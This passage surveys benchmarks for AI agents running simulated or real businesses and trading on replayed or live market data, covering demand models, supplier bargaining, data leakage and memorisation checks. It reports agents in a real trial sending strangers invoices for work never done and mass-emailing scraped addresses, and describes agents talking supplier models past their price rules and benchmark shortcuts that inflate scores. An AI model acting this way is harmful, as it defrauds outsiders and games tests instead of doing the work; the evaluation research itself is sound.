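The cooperative customers in ThinkingBox have roughly the same conversation with every agent, but parties with their own interests adjust to what the agent does. A supplier in *E-Commerce Bench* bargains harder against an agent that concedes quickly, and it leaves the market after a hidden number of orders. Competitors in *CEO-BENCH* catch up faster when the agent improves its product for all customers than for a particular group. Two agents that start in the same position can therefore face quite different problems a month later because of their own choices.

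In Vending-Bench Arena, Andon Labs puts several agents at one location, each with its own vending machine, and price wars follow. An agent's score depends partly on its opponents, so an unchanged model can earn less when a stronger rival joins. Its SWE-bench score, by contrast, does not depend on which other models take the test. Results from competitive evaluations like Arena are comparable only if evaluators keep the opponents fixed or rotate them.

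Luck is also a problem, because a profitable trade may show only that prices rose, whereas a patch that passes sound tests works. In one of the set-ups that Zhao and colleagues tested, one model overtook another in total return 21 times within about 30 days, so the winner would have depended on the day the test ended. Models also add randomness. *AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model made different trades on identical market data, even at a setting meant to remove chance from its output.

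Evaluators normally account for luck by repeating a test, but each period in a live market happens only once. The *LIVEMACE* trial ran from April 13 to May 13, 2026, so a model released in June cannot take part in it. Zhang and colleagues likewise object to live trading tests in general because nobody else can reproduce a result tied to one period. Running 20 copies of an agent side by side would help measure the model's own randomness, but all 20 would still trade in the same month. If they held similar shares, one rally would make them all look skilful.

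### A difference of kind or of degree?

There is a good case that business tests are only harder versions of the old ones, partly because evaluators can still reset a simulation and repeat its random events by reusing the *seed*, the number that fixes them. All runs of *E-Commerce Bench* share one seed, so two agents that took the same actions would finish the year with the same amount of money. *CEO-BENCH* uses separate random number generators for different parts of the simulation. An agent that keeps paying for market research therefore discovers new customer groups in the same order, whatever it does elsewhere in the company.

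This restores the fixed starting state and the easy reset, and it gives every agent the same market. Chance still affects the outcome, because the wording of suppliers' messages, their advertised delivery times and the model's own output vary between runs. Qwen3.7-Max finished the same simulated year with between ¥6,290 and ¥358,790. Fan and colleagues therefore go too far when they attribute any difference in outcome entirely to the agent's policy. A single fixed year may also happen to suit one model's usual behavior.

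Tasks outside business can also have hidden information and open-ended scores. *ProgramBench* agents have to work out what a program does by running it, and UltraHorizon, another benchmark with a definite end, hides the rules of its world from the agent. Kaggle competitions score predictions by how good they are, without a pass mark.

The third argument is that general progress in AI has carried over to business. Andon Labs' trend line for its vending results rises by $822 a month and accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the scores it covers. The line covers only the leading models at each point in time, and record scores can only go up, so the close fit is less impressive than it looks. The rise is still large, and scores also rose in *E-Commerce Bench*, where four successive Qwen models averaged about ¥1,000, ¥47,000, ¥165,000 and ¥416,000.

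Progress is less even than these figures suggest. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol are close on *Vending-Bench 2*, with average balances of $10,937 and $9,619 and margins of error of more than $1,000 on each. In *E-Commerce Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol finished the year with five and a half times the assets of Opus 4.7. Running a business evidently takes several skills, which don't all improve in step with general ability. In *CEO-BENCH*, only three models finished a run with more than the $1 million they started with, and none matched a simple program that follows fixed rules.

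Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked results and how well it does on open-ended ones. They argue that progress on one type is a poor guide to progress on the other. Their evidence comes from CRUX, a project that gives agents long, messy assignments. In its first results on AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents had written. If the gap is real and widening, a model's coding scores will become less and less useful to a business owner.

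The evidence for this is still thin. It concerns only research papers, and a first set of results can show that a gap exists but not that it is growing. Narayanan has also written that the agents' limitations in open-ended research could disappear soon. The argument applies only in part to business, because a bank balance is easy to check. An AI company could train a model on thousands of simulated years, using the final balance as the reward, much as it trains models on code that has to pass tests. The gap between checkable and uncheckable tasks may therefore end up separating simulated businesses from real ones.

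In a seeded simulation, the difference is mostly one of degree. Runs are longer, feedback is worse and the score needs a baseline, but the evaluator can still repeat the test under the same conditions. In a live market or a real business, the difference is one of kind, because the evaluator cannot repeat the test under those conditions, however carefully the grader is designed.

### Choosing an environment

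The designer of a business or trading test therefore has to begin by choosing between four types of environment.

A **simulation** is a world that runs on rules its builders wrote, and its results are only as realistic as those rules. Shi and colleagues checked their demand model against real records from 67 vending machines, and total simulated sales came within 0.7 percent of the actual figure. However, they assumed how customers respond to price and did not check it, so the best price in *AutoVend* may not be the best price for real customers. A simulation that borrows too much from the real world can also let a model rely on memory. Fan and colleagues invented names for their sales promotions because a model that recognised China's largest shopping festival could have set prices using what it already knew about the event.

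A **replay** presents recorded data as if it were happening now. Zhang and colleagues have a model write a trading program and run it on past daily prices of seven assets. The same program always earns the same return on those prices. This tests whether a model can design a strategy, but not whether an agent can carry one out day after day. Recorded prices also cannot react to the agent's trades, and the model may remember from training what happened next.

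**Live paper trading** largely removes the problem of the agent remembering past prices, because the prices do not exist yet when it decides, but evidence can only be collected in real time. The agent also learns nothing about how other traders would respond to its orders, because those orders never reach the market.

An agent that runs a real business can harm its customers. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven agents $300 and a computer for 72 hours and told them to make as much money as possible. The agents earned nothing, spent about $360 on real transactions, and cost about $2,800 to run. One sent strangers invoices totaling more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and another sent mass emails to job seekers whose addresses it had collected from an online forum. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices and disabled the accounts.

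Rules can reduce the risk of running an agent in a real market, but they also change the test. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models started 15 real businesses, which all lost between $18 and $503. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 in capital and that the rules prohibited unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds. The ban on unsolicited messages leaves an agent with fewer ways to find customers.

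The table compares the four types. "Leakage" means the risk that the model already knows something that the test should hide.

| | Simulation | Replay | Live paper trading | Real business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Limited to the rules its builders wrote | Real prices, which do not react to the agent | Real, current prices, but no reaction to the agent's orders | Full, within the rules of the trial |
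| Repeatability | High with a fixed seed, though the model's output still varies | High, since the data stay the same | None for the same period | None for the same period and customers |
| Cost | Building the world, then model use; a *Vending-Bench 2* run produces 60 to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) | Data and model use | Data feeds and model use for the whole trial | Model use, starting capital, losses and supervision |
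| Speed | Faster than real time | Faster than real time | Real time | Real time |
| Leakage | Low if the world is invented; higher if its code is public or it copies real events | High for periods covered by the model's training data | Low, since the outcome lies in the future | Low, since the outcome lies in the future |
| Risk to outsiders | None if the agent cannot reach beyond the simulation | None if the agent can reach only the recorded data | Low if the agent can place only pretend orders | High without limits on messages, payments and promises |

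## Building a simulated business

Anyone who simulates a business has to decide how customers respond to prices, how suppliers bargain and what can go wrong. An agent's score depends on those rules as well as its skill, so someone judging the result needs to know where the rules came from.

### Vending-Bench and its sequel

In the first *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson gave the agent $500 and a machine with 12 slots. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent cannot pay this fee ten days in a row. The starting cash would cover the fee for 250 days, so an agent can go bankrupt sooner only by spending money on goods it fails to sell.

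The agent orders its goods from wholesalers by email. If an address belongs to a real company, the simulation looks the company up online, and the language model GPT-4o replies in its name.

GPT-4o also determines how customers behave. For each product, it sets a reference price, the usual sales at that price, and a *price elasticity*, which is the percentage by which sales change when the price changes by 1 percent. Suppose a snack sells 8 units a day at $2.00 and has an elasticity of −1.5. Raising the price by 25 percent, to $2.50, cuts sales by 37.5 percent, to 5 units. The simulation then adjusts the figure for the day of the week, the month and the weather. It rewards a good variety of products and cuts sales by up to half if the machine offers too many. Finally, it adds random noise, rounds the result and caps it at the stock in the machine.

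Fan and colleagues note that the product and supplier names are real, but the prices and demand come from a language model. An agent that runs on a similar model may make similar guesses about what sells, which would help it in the simulation but not with real customers.

Each run lasted 2,000 messages, however many simulated days that took. An agent that checked its stock often therefore had fewer days to trade than one that mostly waited, and the longest-lasting model reached only day 222. Andon Labs fixed this in *Vending-Bench 2*, where every run covers a full year unless the agent goes bankrupt. The starting cash and daily fee are the same, but the agent now goes bankrupt if it fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Unsold goods, which the first version counted at their wholesale price, no longer add to the score, and the agent's instructions include this rule.

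The second version also adds difficulties based on Andon Labs' experience with real vending machines. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to deliver a worse deal than they offered, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. The research organisation Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times the best model's result.

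### How AutoVend turns a price into sales

For *AutoVend*, Shi and colleagues wrote an explicit demand formula and estimated much of it from sales records. Every simulated day, each product in each machine gets an attraction score:

w = b × √F × min(1, q/5) × (p/r)^(−ε) × E

- b is the product's basic appeal at that machine.
- F is how full the machine is, from 0 to 1. A machine that is a quarter full gets half the attraction of a full one.
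- q is the number of units on the shelf. Having fewer than five reduces the attraction, so three units give a factor of 0.6.
- p is the price, r is the reference price and ε is the elasticity, which lies between 2.4 and 3.5 depending on the type of site.
- E covers temperature, rain and holidays.

The simulation adds up the scores of all the products in the machine to get a total, W. The expected number of purchases is U × W / (U + W), where U is the weight of buying nothing. A more attractive selection brings this number closer to U but never above it. Economists call this kind of model a multinomial logit.

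The simulation multiplies the expected number of purchases by a random factor that averages one, then draws the day's total from a Poisson distribution with the result as its mean. The Poisson distribution is the standard choice for counts of independent events. The random factor partly carries over from one day to the next, so busy and quiet spells tend to last. Each purchase goes to a product with probability w/W, and purchases beyond that product's stock on the shelf are lost.

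This example shows what a price rise does before the random draw. Suppose U is 30 and the goods in the machine have a total attraction of 60, including 20 for cola. This ratio is close to Shi and colleagues' estimate for a typical real shelf. Every product costs 2.60 yuan and sells at its reference price of 4 yuan, and ε is 3. Raising a product's price to 4.80 yuan multiplies its attraction by 1.2⁻³, or 0.579.

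| | All at 4 yuan | Cola at 4.80 | All at 4.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction of cola | 20 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Attraction of other goods | 40 | 40 | 23.1 |
| Expected cola sales | 6.7 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Expected other sales | 13.3 | 14.7 | 10.7 |
| Gross profit, yuan a day | 28.00 | 29.96 | 35.41 |

When only cola's price rises, cola sales fall by 36 percent, but many of those customers buy something else from the machine. When all prices rise, total sales fall by about 20 percent and profit rises by 26 percent. Total sales respond much less than an elasticity of 3 suggests because that elasticity applies to the attraction scores, and customers can only choose another product from the machine or buy nothing.

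An agent would struggle to see any of this in a single day's figures. With the spread that Shi and colleagues took from real records, daily purchases at a machine that averages 20 a day have a standard deviation of about 13. Sales could easily rise by chance on the day after a price increase, so the agent has to compare many days or many machines.

### Testing the simulation against real sales

The sales records cover 220,128 units sold over six months from 99 machines that a commercial vending company operates. Shi and colleagues divided each product's sales by its exposure, because a product that few machines stock sells few units however popular it is. Exposure counts the days on which machines offered the product and gives busier machines more weight. If a product had few records, the researchers moved its estimate towards the average for similar products.

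They also adjusted for the mix of drinks and snacks sold at each type of site. Then they scaled each simulated machine so that, with a typical real shelf, it would sell as much per day as the real machine had. To set U, they measured how much a machine's sales rose when its shelf became more attractive. By their estimate, a full shelf of the most appealing products would sell only 1.42 times as much as a typical one, which limits how much an agent can gain from better stocking.

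A model that fits old records may still predict new ones badly, so Shi and colleagues held back the last eight weeks and re-estimated the parameters from the earlier data. For 67 machines, they used inventory records to reconstruct what was on the shelves each day, ran the simulation on those shelves with 100 seeds, and compared the simulated sales with the real ones.

Total simulated sales came within 0.7 percent of the real figure, but the error for individual machines was much larger. Shi and colleagues added up the absolute differences between simulated and real sales for every machine and week, then divided by total real sales. The result was 0.473. The total was more accurate because errors in opposite directions cancel when sales are added together. If two machines sell 60 and 140 units and the simulation gives 100 for each, the total is exactly right, but the error is 80/200, or 0.4.

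The simulation's error of 0.473 was lower than that of two simple methods. A naive method, which kept each machine's earlier sales level and spread it evenly over the products on the shelf, had an error of 0.606. Carrying forward each machine's average from the previous four weeks gave 0.561. The simulation also came closer than the naive method to the real mix of product types, but it is a rough guide to any one machine in any one week.

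The test did not validate how simulated demand responds to price and weather, because Shi and colleagues replayed every shelf at reference prices and in neutral weather. They chose the elasticities themselves. In the example above, raising all prices by 20 percent increases profit as long as ε is below about 5.5. If real customers had an elasticity of 6, the same change would reduce daily profit from 28.00 to 26.47 yuan. The simulation is therefore a better test of how an agent chooses products than of how it sets prices.

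### Demand almost without chance

Fan and colleagues made demand in *E-Commerce Bench* almost entirely deterministic. The simulation starts with what a product category normally sells in that type of store and multiplies this figure by six factors: the response to the price, a 30 percent uplift at weekends, any promotion the store has joined, the season, current events such as a storm, and the store's reputation. It then reduces the result according to how much the category and the store are already selling, and caps it at the stock on the shelf. Only the rounding is random, so an expected 4.3 units becomes either 4 or 5, depending on the seed that all runs share.

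The reductions can outweigh everything else. For one accessory on a Saturday during a promotion, the six factors gave 128.2 units, but the store sold 9. The category limit alone cut demand by a factor of 7.5, because the store was already full of similar goods. If an agent lists ten nearly identical phone cases, they mostly take sales from one another.

Sixteen of the 60 categories have an unusual price curve, in which demand peaks at the reference price and falls equally on both sides. Outside promotions, a 20 percent discount therefore loses as many sales as a 20 percent increase. This may suit goods whose buyers distrust a low price, though Fan and colleagues constructed the curves after analysing the logs of a real shopping platform and did not take them directly from the data. An agent that assumes discounts always sell more will do badly in these categories. Its poor results might mean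 that it learns poorly, or only that it had a reasonable belief about real shops.

### Suppliers that cannot be talked below their floor

Letting a language model play the supplier, as *Vending-Bench* does, makes the emails lively but causes two problems. First, the model may ask for different prices in different runs, so one agent can get a better deal than another by luck. Second, even if the supplier has instructions never to sell below ¥100, a sufficiently eloquent agent can talk it into accepting ¥80. Fan and colleagues say the benchmark then becomes a "jailbreaking contest", won by the agent best at getting another model to break its rules.

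They solve this by splitting each supplier into a set of fixed rules that decides every price and a language model that only puts the decision into words. They adapted the rules from *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a bargaining test in which the simulated counterpart has a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance.

One supplier, Ridge Express, quotes ¥149.81 per unit for a health product. The agent can use a public reference price of ¥199.75 as a guide for resale, but it never sees the supplier's floor of ¥101.27. The two sides are dividing the ¥98.48 per unit between the floor and the reference price, and an agent that accepts the first quote gets about half of it.

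When the agent makes an offer, the rules go through three steps:

1. They may accept, but only at or above the floor. The probability rises with the price, the supplier's urgency and the number of rounds so far.
2. If the offer is below the floor, they may end the talks, but only from the fifth round onwards.
3. Otherwise, they make a counter-offer that closes part of the gap between the last quote and the floor, with a little random noise. The part is smaller if the agent has been raising its offers quickly.

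A neutral supplier with an urgency of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 closes about 30 percent of the gap between its quote and its floor when the agent has not raised its offer. Without noise, the quote would fall from ¥149.81 to about ¥135, and later cuts would get smaller as the quote approached the floor.

Fan and colleagues print a session from day 83 of one run, in which GPT-5.6 Sol wanted 50 units.

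| Agent's move | Supplier's response |
|---|---|
| Offers ¥102.00 | Asks ¥131.44 |
| Offers ¥103.11, the price of its last order | Asks ¥118.92 |
| Offers ¥110.00, "final recurring-volume offer" | Asks ¥116.74 |
| Accepts ¥116.74 | Deal |

The simulation rejected all three offers even though they were above the hidden floor, because acceptance is probabilistic. For the neutral supplier described above, an offer of ¥110 at that stage has roughly an even chance of being accepted. The agent got 84 percent of the available ¥98.48, but it paid ¥13.63 more per unit than the time before.

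The language model that writes the supplier's messages cannot change any of these prices. The agent puts its offers in a marked block that a program reads, and a deal goes through only if the offer matches the current quote to within half a cent. If the supplier's model wrote "¥90 is fine" by mistake, the agent still could not buy at ¥90. One exception is a supplier's paid membership scheme, where a separate program judges from the agent's wording whether it has agreed to join, and charges it ¥1,000 if so.

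The same mechanism runs the fraudulent suppliers. Three of the five scams work through the negotiation, using a membership fee, a promised future discount or false urgency. These suppliers open with the usual quote but have a higher price floor, which would be ¥110.26 for the Ridge Express product. They also lower their price more slowly, by 0.8 to 1.7 percent of the reference price per counter-offer, compared with 3.9 to 9.9 percent for honest suppliers. An agent can notice this by haggling, but if it accepts the first quote, it has only the supplier's story to judge by. In the other two scams, the supplier bargains normally and then delivers too few units or defective ones.

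This design makes the bargaining much less realistic. The rules use the history of price offers and ignore everything else the agent writes. In the Ridge Express session, the agent promised immediate payment and regular orders, but neither promise could lower the price. Nor could a larger order or a better quote from a rival, although both would matter to most real suppliers. The supplier mentions past deals, but they do not affect its price floor. A high bargaining score in *E-Commerce Bench* therefore shows that an agent makes patient, well-chosen offers, but it is weak evidence that the agent could negotiate a real supply contract.

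Two agents that make the same offers get the same prices, because the random numbers behind each supplier's decisions depend only on the supplier, the product and how many times the two sides have bargained over it. But the wording of suppliers' messages and the advertised delivery times still vary between runs. The wording matters most for spotting fraud, because the signs of a membership scam are mainly in what the supplier writes. Differences between models in fraud avoidance are therefore noisier than differences in the prices they pay.

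### What other simulations add

Other teams have simulated other kinds of business. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in charge of a supermarket, and *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts it in charge of a start-up that earns its income from client contracts. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shop that trades with businesses in other countries, and *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) simulates an online clothes shop. *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which 20 language models compete as retailers.

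| Simulation | What it adds | What it leaves out or simplifies |
|---|---|---|
| *RetailBench* | Demand built on a supermarket chain's records; 96 products competing for 40 shelf places; supplier quality that shows only in returns and reviews | Rival shops, bargaining, promotions and staff |
| *YC-Bench* | Pay that rises with every completed contract; trusted clients whose jobs need less work; clients that hide how much work a job needs | Hiring, firing and bargaining with suppliers |
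| *Business Arena* | Real Alibaba.com listings; tariffs, market approvals and fines; rivals that change their prices | Opening stock arrives without a shipping delay |
| *StoreBench* | Working shop software with 18 months of order history; market shocks with clear, vague or no warning | The shop and its history are invented, and the full environment is private |
| *Market-Bench* | Auctions for scarce stock; slogans that decide which buyers notice a seller | Only six rounds; buyers take the cheapest seller they notice |

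*RetailBench* has a stronger basis for its prices than *AutoVend*. It uses records from the Dominick's supermarket chain that include past prices as well as sales, so Zhang and colleagues could base their simulated customers' price sensitivity on observed behaviour. These records are still imperfect evidence. For example, a shop that discounts barbecue food just before a summer holiday will sell more of it partly because of the holiday, so a simple estimate would overstate the discount's effect. The reviews, news events, returns and supplier behaviour are partly or wholly artificial, and Zhang and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test that cannot forecast a real shop's finances.

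A simulated business needs realistic behaviour as well as rich product data. *MerchantBench* (2026) draws on 98,843 real product records, compared with 6,886 products in *E-Commerce Bench*, but according to Fan and colleagues it has neither bargaining nor dishonest suppliers. An agent could therefore do well on it and still be easy to cheat.

*YC-Bench* creates difficulty without any randomness after the start. About a third of the clients are traps that offer attractive fees. Once the agent accepts one of their jobs, the simulation increases the work until the deadline is almost impossible to meet. Missing it costs 35 percent of the advertised fee. The agent can identify these clients only from its own record of failures. In *Vending-Bench 2*, by contrast, an agent can often reject a bad supplier after seeing the quote.

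*Market-Bench* handles persuasion differently from *E-Commerce Bench*. Each retailer writes a slogan, and a program turns the slogan and a hidden description of each buyer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The closer the match, the more likely the buyer is to notice the seller. Slogans therefore affect income, but there is no model playing a customer that a seller could trick. However, a slogan can match a description closely without appealing to a person. In practice, the models' average matching scores differed little, ranging from 0.64 to 0.69, while their profits ranged from a small loss to more than 36,000.

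### Fair warnings and false shortcuts

A simulation should surprise the agent, but only with events it could have detected, because other surprises test only luck. In *StoreBench*, some shocks come with an official alert, some with vague reports in the trade press, and some appear only in the shop's own sales. In *Business Arena*, festival dates are easy to look up, search trends need some interpretation, and early reports of market events may be true or false. Pan and colleagues say they always provide enough public evidence for a careful agent to tell a real signal from a rumour.

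Builders also have to check that the text an agent reads matches the simulation's rules. *E-Commerce Bench* has a raw-material shortage in November that should raise suppliers' costs, but the program never applies the increase. An agent that believes the news and stocks up early saves nothing and pays for extra storage. Its orders may also arrive late, because the shortage does lengthen delivery times for some types of store. The benchmark also describes return rates too favourably in 20 of the 60 categories. Fan and colleagues found and disclosed both faults themselves.

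They also disclosed a leak in the suppliers' email addresses. Each address ends in an identification number, and within every category the honest suppliers have lower numbers than the fraudulent ones. An agent that noticed this could avoid every fraud without sending a message. Apparently none did, because every model contacted fraudulent suppliers roughly in proportion to their share of the list. A model trained repeatedly in this environment might well find the pattern, and its fraud score would then mean very little.

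Shortcuts like this are hard to find by reading the code, so some teams test for them. Pan and colleagues take individual parts of their simulation, such as customer service or compliance, and compare what happens when a seller uses them properly, neglects them or misuses them. If a seller does better by neglecting them, the simulation rewards the wrong thing. Raghuvanshi and colleagues reviewed 756 early runs of *StoreBench* for tricks that raised the score without good trading. They blocked each trick and wrote a program that tries all of them. After the fixes, this program averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while simple programs that traded honestly averaged between 0.46 and 0.76.

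They also rebalance the scenario if a program that ships every order but makes no business decisions does not score clearly below one that uses judgement. These tests cover only known tricks and the strategies that somebody thought to program, so a stronger agent may still find a new one. Outsiders cannot search the full *StoreBench* environment for other tricks because it is private, but anyone can inspect the published code of *E-Commerce Bench*.

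## Testing on real market data without revealing the future

Testing on recorded market prices avoids having to invent how the market behaves, but the records also contain what happened after each decision. If news with the wrong date or the model's memory reveals some of this to the agent, the agent will look more skilful than it is.

### How a replay runs

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, presents a replay called rta-bench-1, in which agents trade the shares of 56 large US companies. It covers the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and a mostly rising market from January 2 to November 11, 2026. Each run starts with $100,000 and goes through the same steps over and over:

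1. The harness moves forward five trading days, to just after the market closes, which is usually at 4 p.m. in New York.
2. It builds a prompt from information that existed at that moment. The prompt describes the market, the agent's holdings, and each stock's recent price movements and news.
3. The model replies with a list of orders. An empty list leaves the holdings as they are.
4. The harness fills the orders at the next trading day's opening price and subtracts trading costs.

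The costs start at 5 basis points, or 0.05 percent of the order. The harness then adds a tenth of the overnight percentage change in price. If a stock closes at $100 and opens at $102, a $10,000 order incurs a $5 base charge plus $20 for the overnight change. The harness charges more for large orders, because in a real market they would push the price against the buyer.

Filling orders at the next open matters because an agent that uses the closing price to decide could not also have traded at that price. Other replays are less strict. In *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), agents see the day's opening price and then trade at that price with no trading costs.

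Even tiny trading costs can change a result. *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on options, contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a set date. In one task, the agents traded options that expired the same day. Three models made small average gains when the simulator worsened each price by $0.0001 per contract. Raising this penalty to $0.0050, the amount implied by the typical gap between buying and selling prices in the data, eliminated all three gains.

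### News that arrives too early

Many replays match headlines to prices by date alone. If a company raises its profit forecast at 4:05 p.m. on Monday and its shares jump overnight, such a replay pairs the headline with Monday's closing price, which the market set five minutes before the news.

| | Matched by date | Replayed by publication time |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | $100.00, Monday's close | $104.00, Tuesday's open |
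| Sell | $104.20, Tuesday's close | $104.20, Tuesday's close |
| Return before costs | 4.2 percent | 0.2 percent |

The trade in the first column was impossible, because anyone who had read the headline could no longer buy at $100.

Wang measured the effect with a simple rule on the 2026 data. The rule buys a stock and holds it for one day when a headline reports that the company beat profit estimates or raised its outlook. After a miss or a cut, the rule sells the stock short, betting that its price will fall. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade over 444 trades when Wang matched headlines by date and traded from one close to the next. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade over 458 trades when the same headlines were replayed by publication time and trades were made from the next open.

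The 178 headlines published after the close account for the difference. Trades on them earned an average of 103.0 basis points when matched by date and lost 8.3 when replayed by publication time. If each headline led to one trade, these trades made about 18,300 basis points in the date-matched version, more than the roughly 14,200 made by all 444 trades. The other 266 trades therefore lost about 15 basis points on average, and the rule's entire profit came from news published too late to trade on at those prices.

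The error is worst for news about company results, because companies often publish it in the evening. In Wang's data, 39 percent of the headlines with new facts about earnings came out after the close, compared with 1 percent of those about analysts' ratings. Wang also compared the two methods for good and bad news about earnings and forecasts in each of the three periods. Matching by date gave the higher return in all 12 cases.

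An agent does not always profit from seeing the news early. Wang showed GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash the evening headlines before they chose their trades, but still filled their orders at the next open. Over 18 pairs of runs, their returns were 1.4 percentage points lower than without the early headlines, with a margin of error from −4.4 to +1.9. The price had already reacted to the news by the time the orders were filled. A replay is therefore most misleading when it gives agents early news and also lets them trade at prices from before the news.

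When a record has no reliable time, rta-bench-1 assumes a late one. A headline with a date but no time counts from the end of that day. If a time has no time zone, the harness assumes New York time. If the time was really in UTC, which is ahead of New York, the agent sees the headline four or five hours late rather than early.

The choice of stocks can also reveal the future. The 56 companies in rta-bench-1 are among the largest in the US today, so a replay that starts in 2020 includes only companies that later did well or at least stayed large. A portfolio split equally among all 56 returned 40.1 percent in 2020, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index returned 17.2 percent. Wang acknowledges this bias. To avoid it, a benchmark builder would have to choose the companies from a list published before the replay's first day, including those that later shrank or failed.

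### Checking the replay with a random future

Software can misuse correct timestamps, so Wang also tests the finished replay. The check replaces every price and headline after a chosen cut day with random ones. It then runs the model's recorded replies through this altered market and compares the new prompts with the originals. Every prompt up to the cut must match its original character for character. If one has changed, information from after the cut must have reached it. The check uses three cut days per run and takes little compute because it never calls the model again.

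The placement of the cuts matters. Suppose an agent makes decisions after the market closes on days 5, 10, 15 and so on, and a bug puts each evening's headlines into that day's prompt.

- **Cut after the close on day 12.** The prompt for day 10 wrongly includes that evening's headlines, but they come before the cut, so they stay the same. The prompt for day 15 does change, but the check ignores prompts after the cut. The fault goes unnoticed.
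- **Cut after the close on day 10.** That evening's headlines are now random. The prompt for day 10 changes, and the check catches the fault.

Wang planted four faults in each of 12 recorded runs, making 48 cases. Three of the faults revealed information from up to one day ahead: matching news by date, printing the next day's returns in the prompt, and reading headline times as four hours earlier than they were. The fourth dated 5% of headlines three days too early.

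The software originally placed its cuts at 30, 55 and 80 percent of each period. In 2026, none of them fell on a decision day, and the check missed all 12 short leaks in that period's runs, including leaks that put the next day's returns in the prompt. It caught the other 36 leaks. After Wang moved each cut to the nearest decision day, the check caught all 48 with no false alarms.

Other builders could easily make the same mistake. If an agent decides every fifth day and three cuts fall on random days, the chance that none lands on a decision day is 0.8³, or about 51 percent.

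The check finds only leaks that cross a cut, so even with well-placed cuts it could miss a rare fault elsewhere in the period. It also depends on the news supplier's timestamps. If the supplier dated a headline too early, the check would leave it in place as old news. The check cannot detect what the model learned about the period in training.

### What models remember about past markets

Wang tested models' memory by asking them how a named stock moved over a named 20-day window, without giving them any data. The score is a rank correlation, which compares the order of the guesses with the order of the actual moves. A score of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and random guessing scores 0 on average.

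For windows in 2022, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.69. It named the right direction 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after its training data end, its score fell to 0.25. The margins of error are wide (0.51 to 0.80 for 2022 and −0.05 to 0.55 for the later windows), and the later range includes zero, so that score may reflect no ability.

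Memory also differs between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.52 for 2022, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.24, and the small Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.06. A ranking based on 2022 could therefore favour models that remember the year well over models that trade well.

A model that can recall a price move when asked may not use that knowledge when it trades. Wang also asked GPT-5.6 Luna to forecast the next 20 days from market data, with and without the companies' names. Including the names did not improve its forecasts. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one model and one type of question.

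Evaluators use periods that the model cannot have read about, or hide the details that would let it recognise the period. Telling a model to ignore what it remembers is unreliable. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier forecasting research in which such instructions failed.

### Trading only after the training cutoff

Chen and colleagues built StockBench around a period that was new to the models they tested. The agents traded 20 large US stocks every day from March 3 to June 30, 2025, using prices, company data and up to five recent news articles per stock. The team ran each model three times.

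This protection is lost for models with later training cutoffs. Four of the six models that Wang tested in 2026 have cutoffs after June 2025, so their training data may include StockBench's original period. Chen and colleagues plan to keep updating the data, but market conditions change between periods, so scores from different periods are not directly comparable. Researchers have to run the older models again on the new data to compare them with newer ones.

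The safe period is also short. StockBench covers only 82 trading days, and its results depend heavily on which months those are. According to the paper's abstract, most models struggled to beat buying all 20 stocks and holding them, but in the results 8 of the 13 models earned more than that strategy's 0.4 percent return. Chen and colleagues also tried two other periods. Every agent did worse than the buy-and-hold strategy in January to April 2025, when the market fell, and better in May to August, when it rose, with GPT-OSS-120B moving from last place to first.

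In rta-bench-1, models with different training cutoffs can trade the same period. If a model's cutoff falls within the period, Wang also calculates a separate score for the part after the cutoff. For Claude Haiku 5.5, whose training data run to June 2026, that part lasts only about four and a half months.

### Hiding names and dates

Evaluators can use older and longer records if they hide the details that identify the period. Zhu and colleagues do this in KTD-FIN, a benchmark that covers 300 large Chinese stocks from January 2024 to April 2026. Its harness replaces each stock's name with a code such as `asset_0006` and each date with a day number. When the agent asks a tool about `asset_0006`, the harness looks up the real stock and changes the name back to the code before returning the answer. The codes stay the same within a run, so the agent can follow a stock over time, but they change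 between runs.

Zhu and colleagues compared how one model, Step-3.5-Flash, explained its trades at each of the benchmark's four levels of masking. The agent received only prices and trading volumes, so anything it wrote about a company's business had to come from memory.

| Level | Stock names | Dates | What the explanations mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Real | Real | Companies, industries and a price jump on a particular past date |
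| Stock-blind | Hidden | Real | Vague remarks about valuation and company fundamentals |
| Date-blind | Real | Hidden | Industries and the supposed safety of particular companies |
| Blinded | Hidden | Hidden | Price changes, volatility and the stock's rank |

In another test, the model received only the stock identifiers and its account details. Real names alone were enough to make it trade, and it lost a little money. When the names were hidden, it kept everything in cash.

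However, masking hardly changed the returns. When the model could look up market data with tools, its median return was −2.11 percent with everything visible and −1.83 percent with everything hidden. Memory shaped how the model justified its trades, but there is little sign that it improved returns. Zhu and colleagues tested all four levels of masking only on this model, so other models may behave differently.

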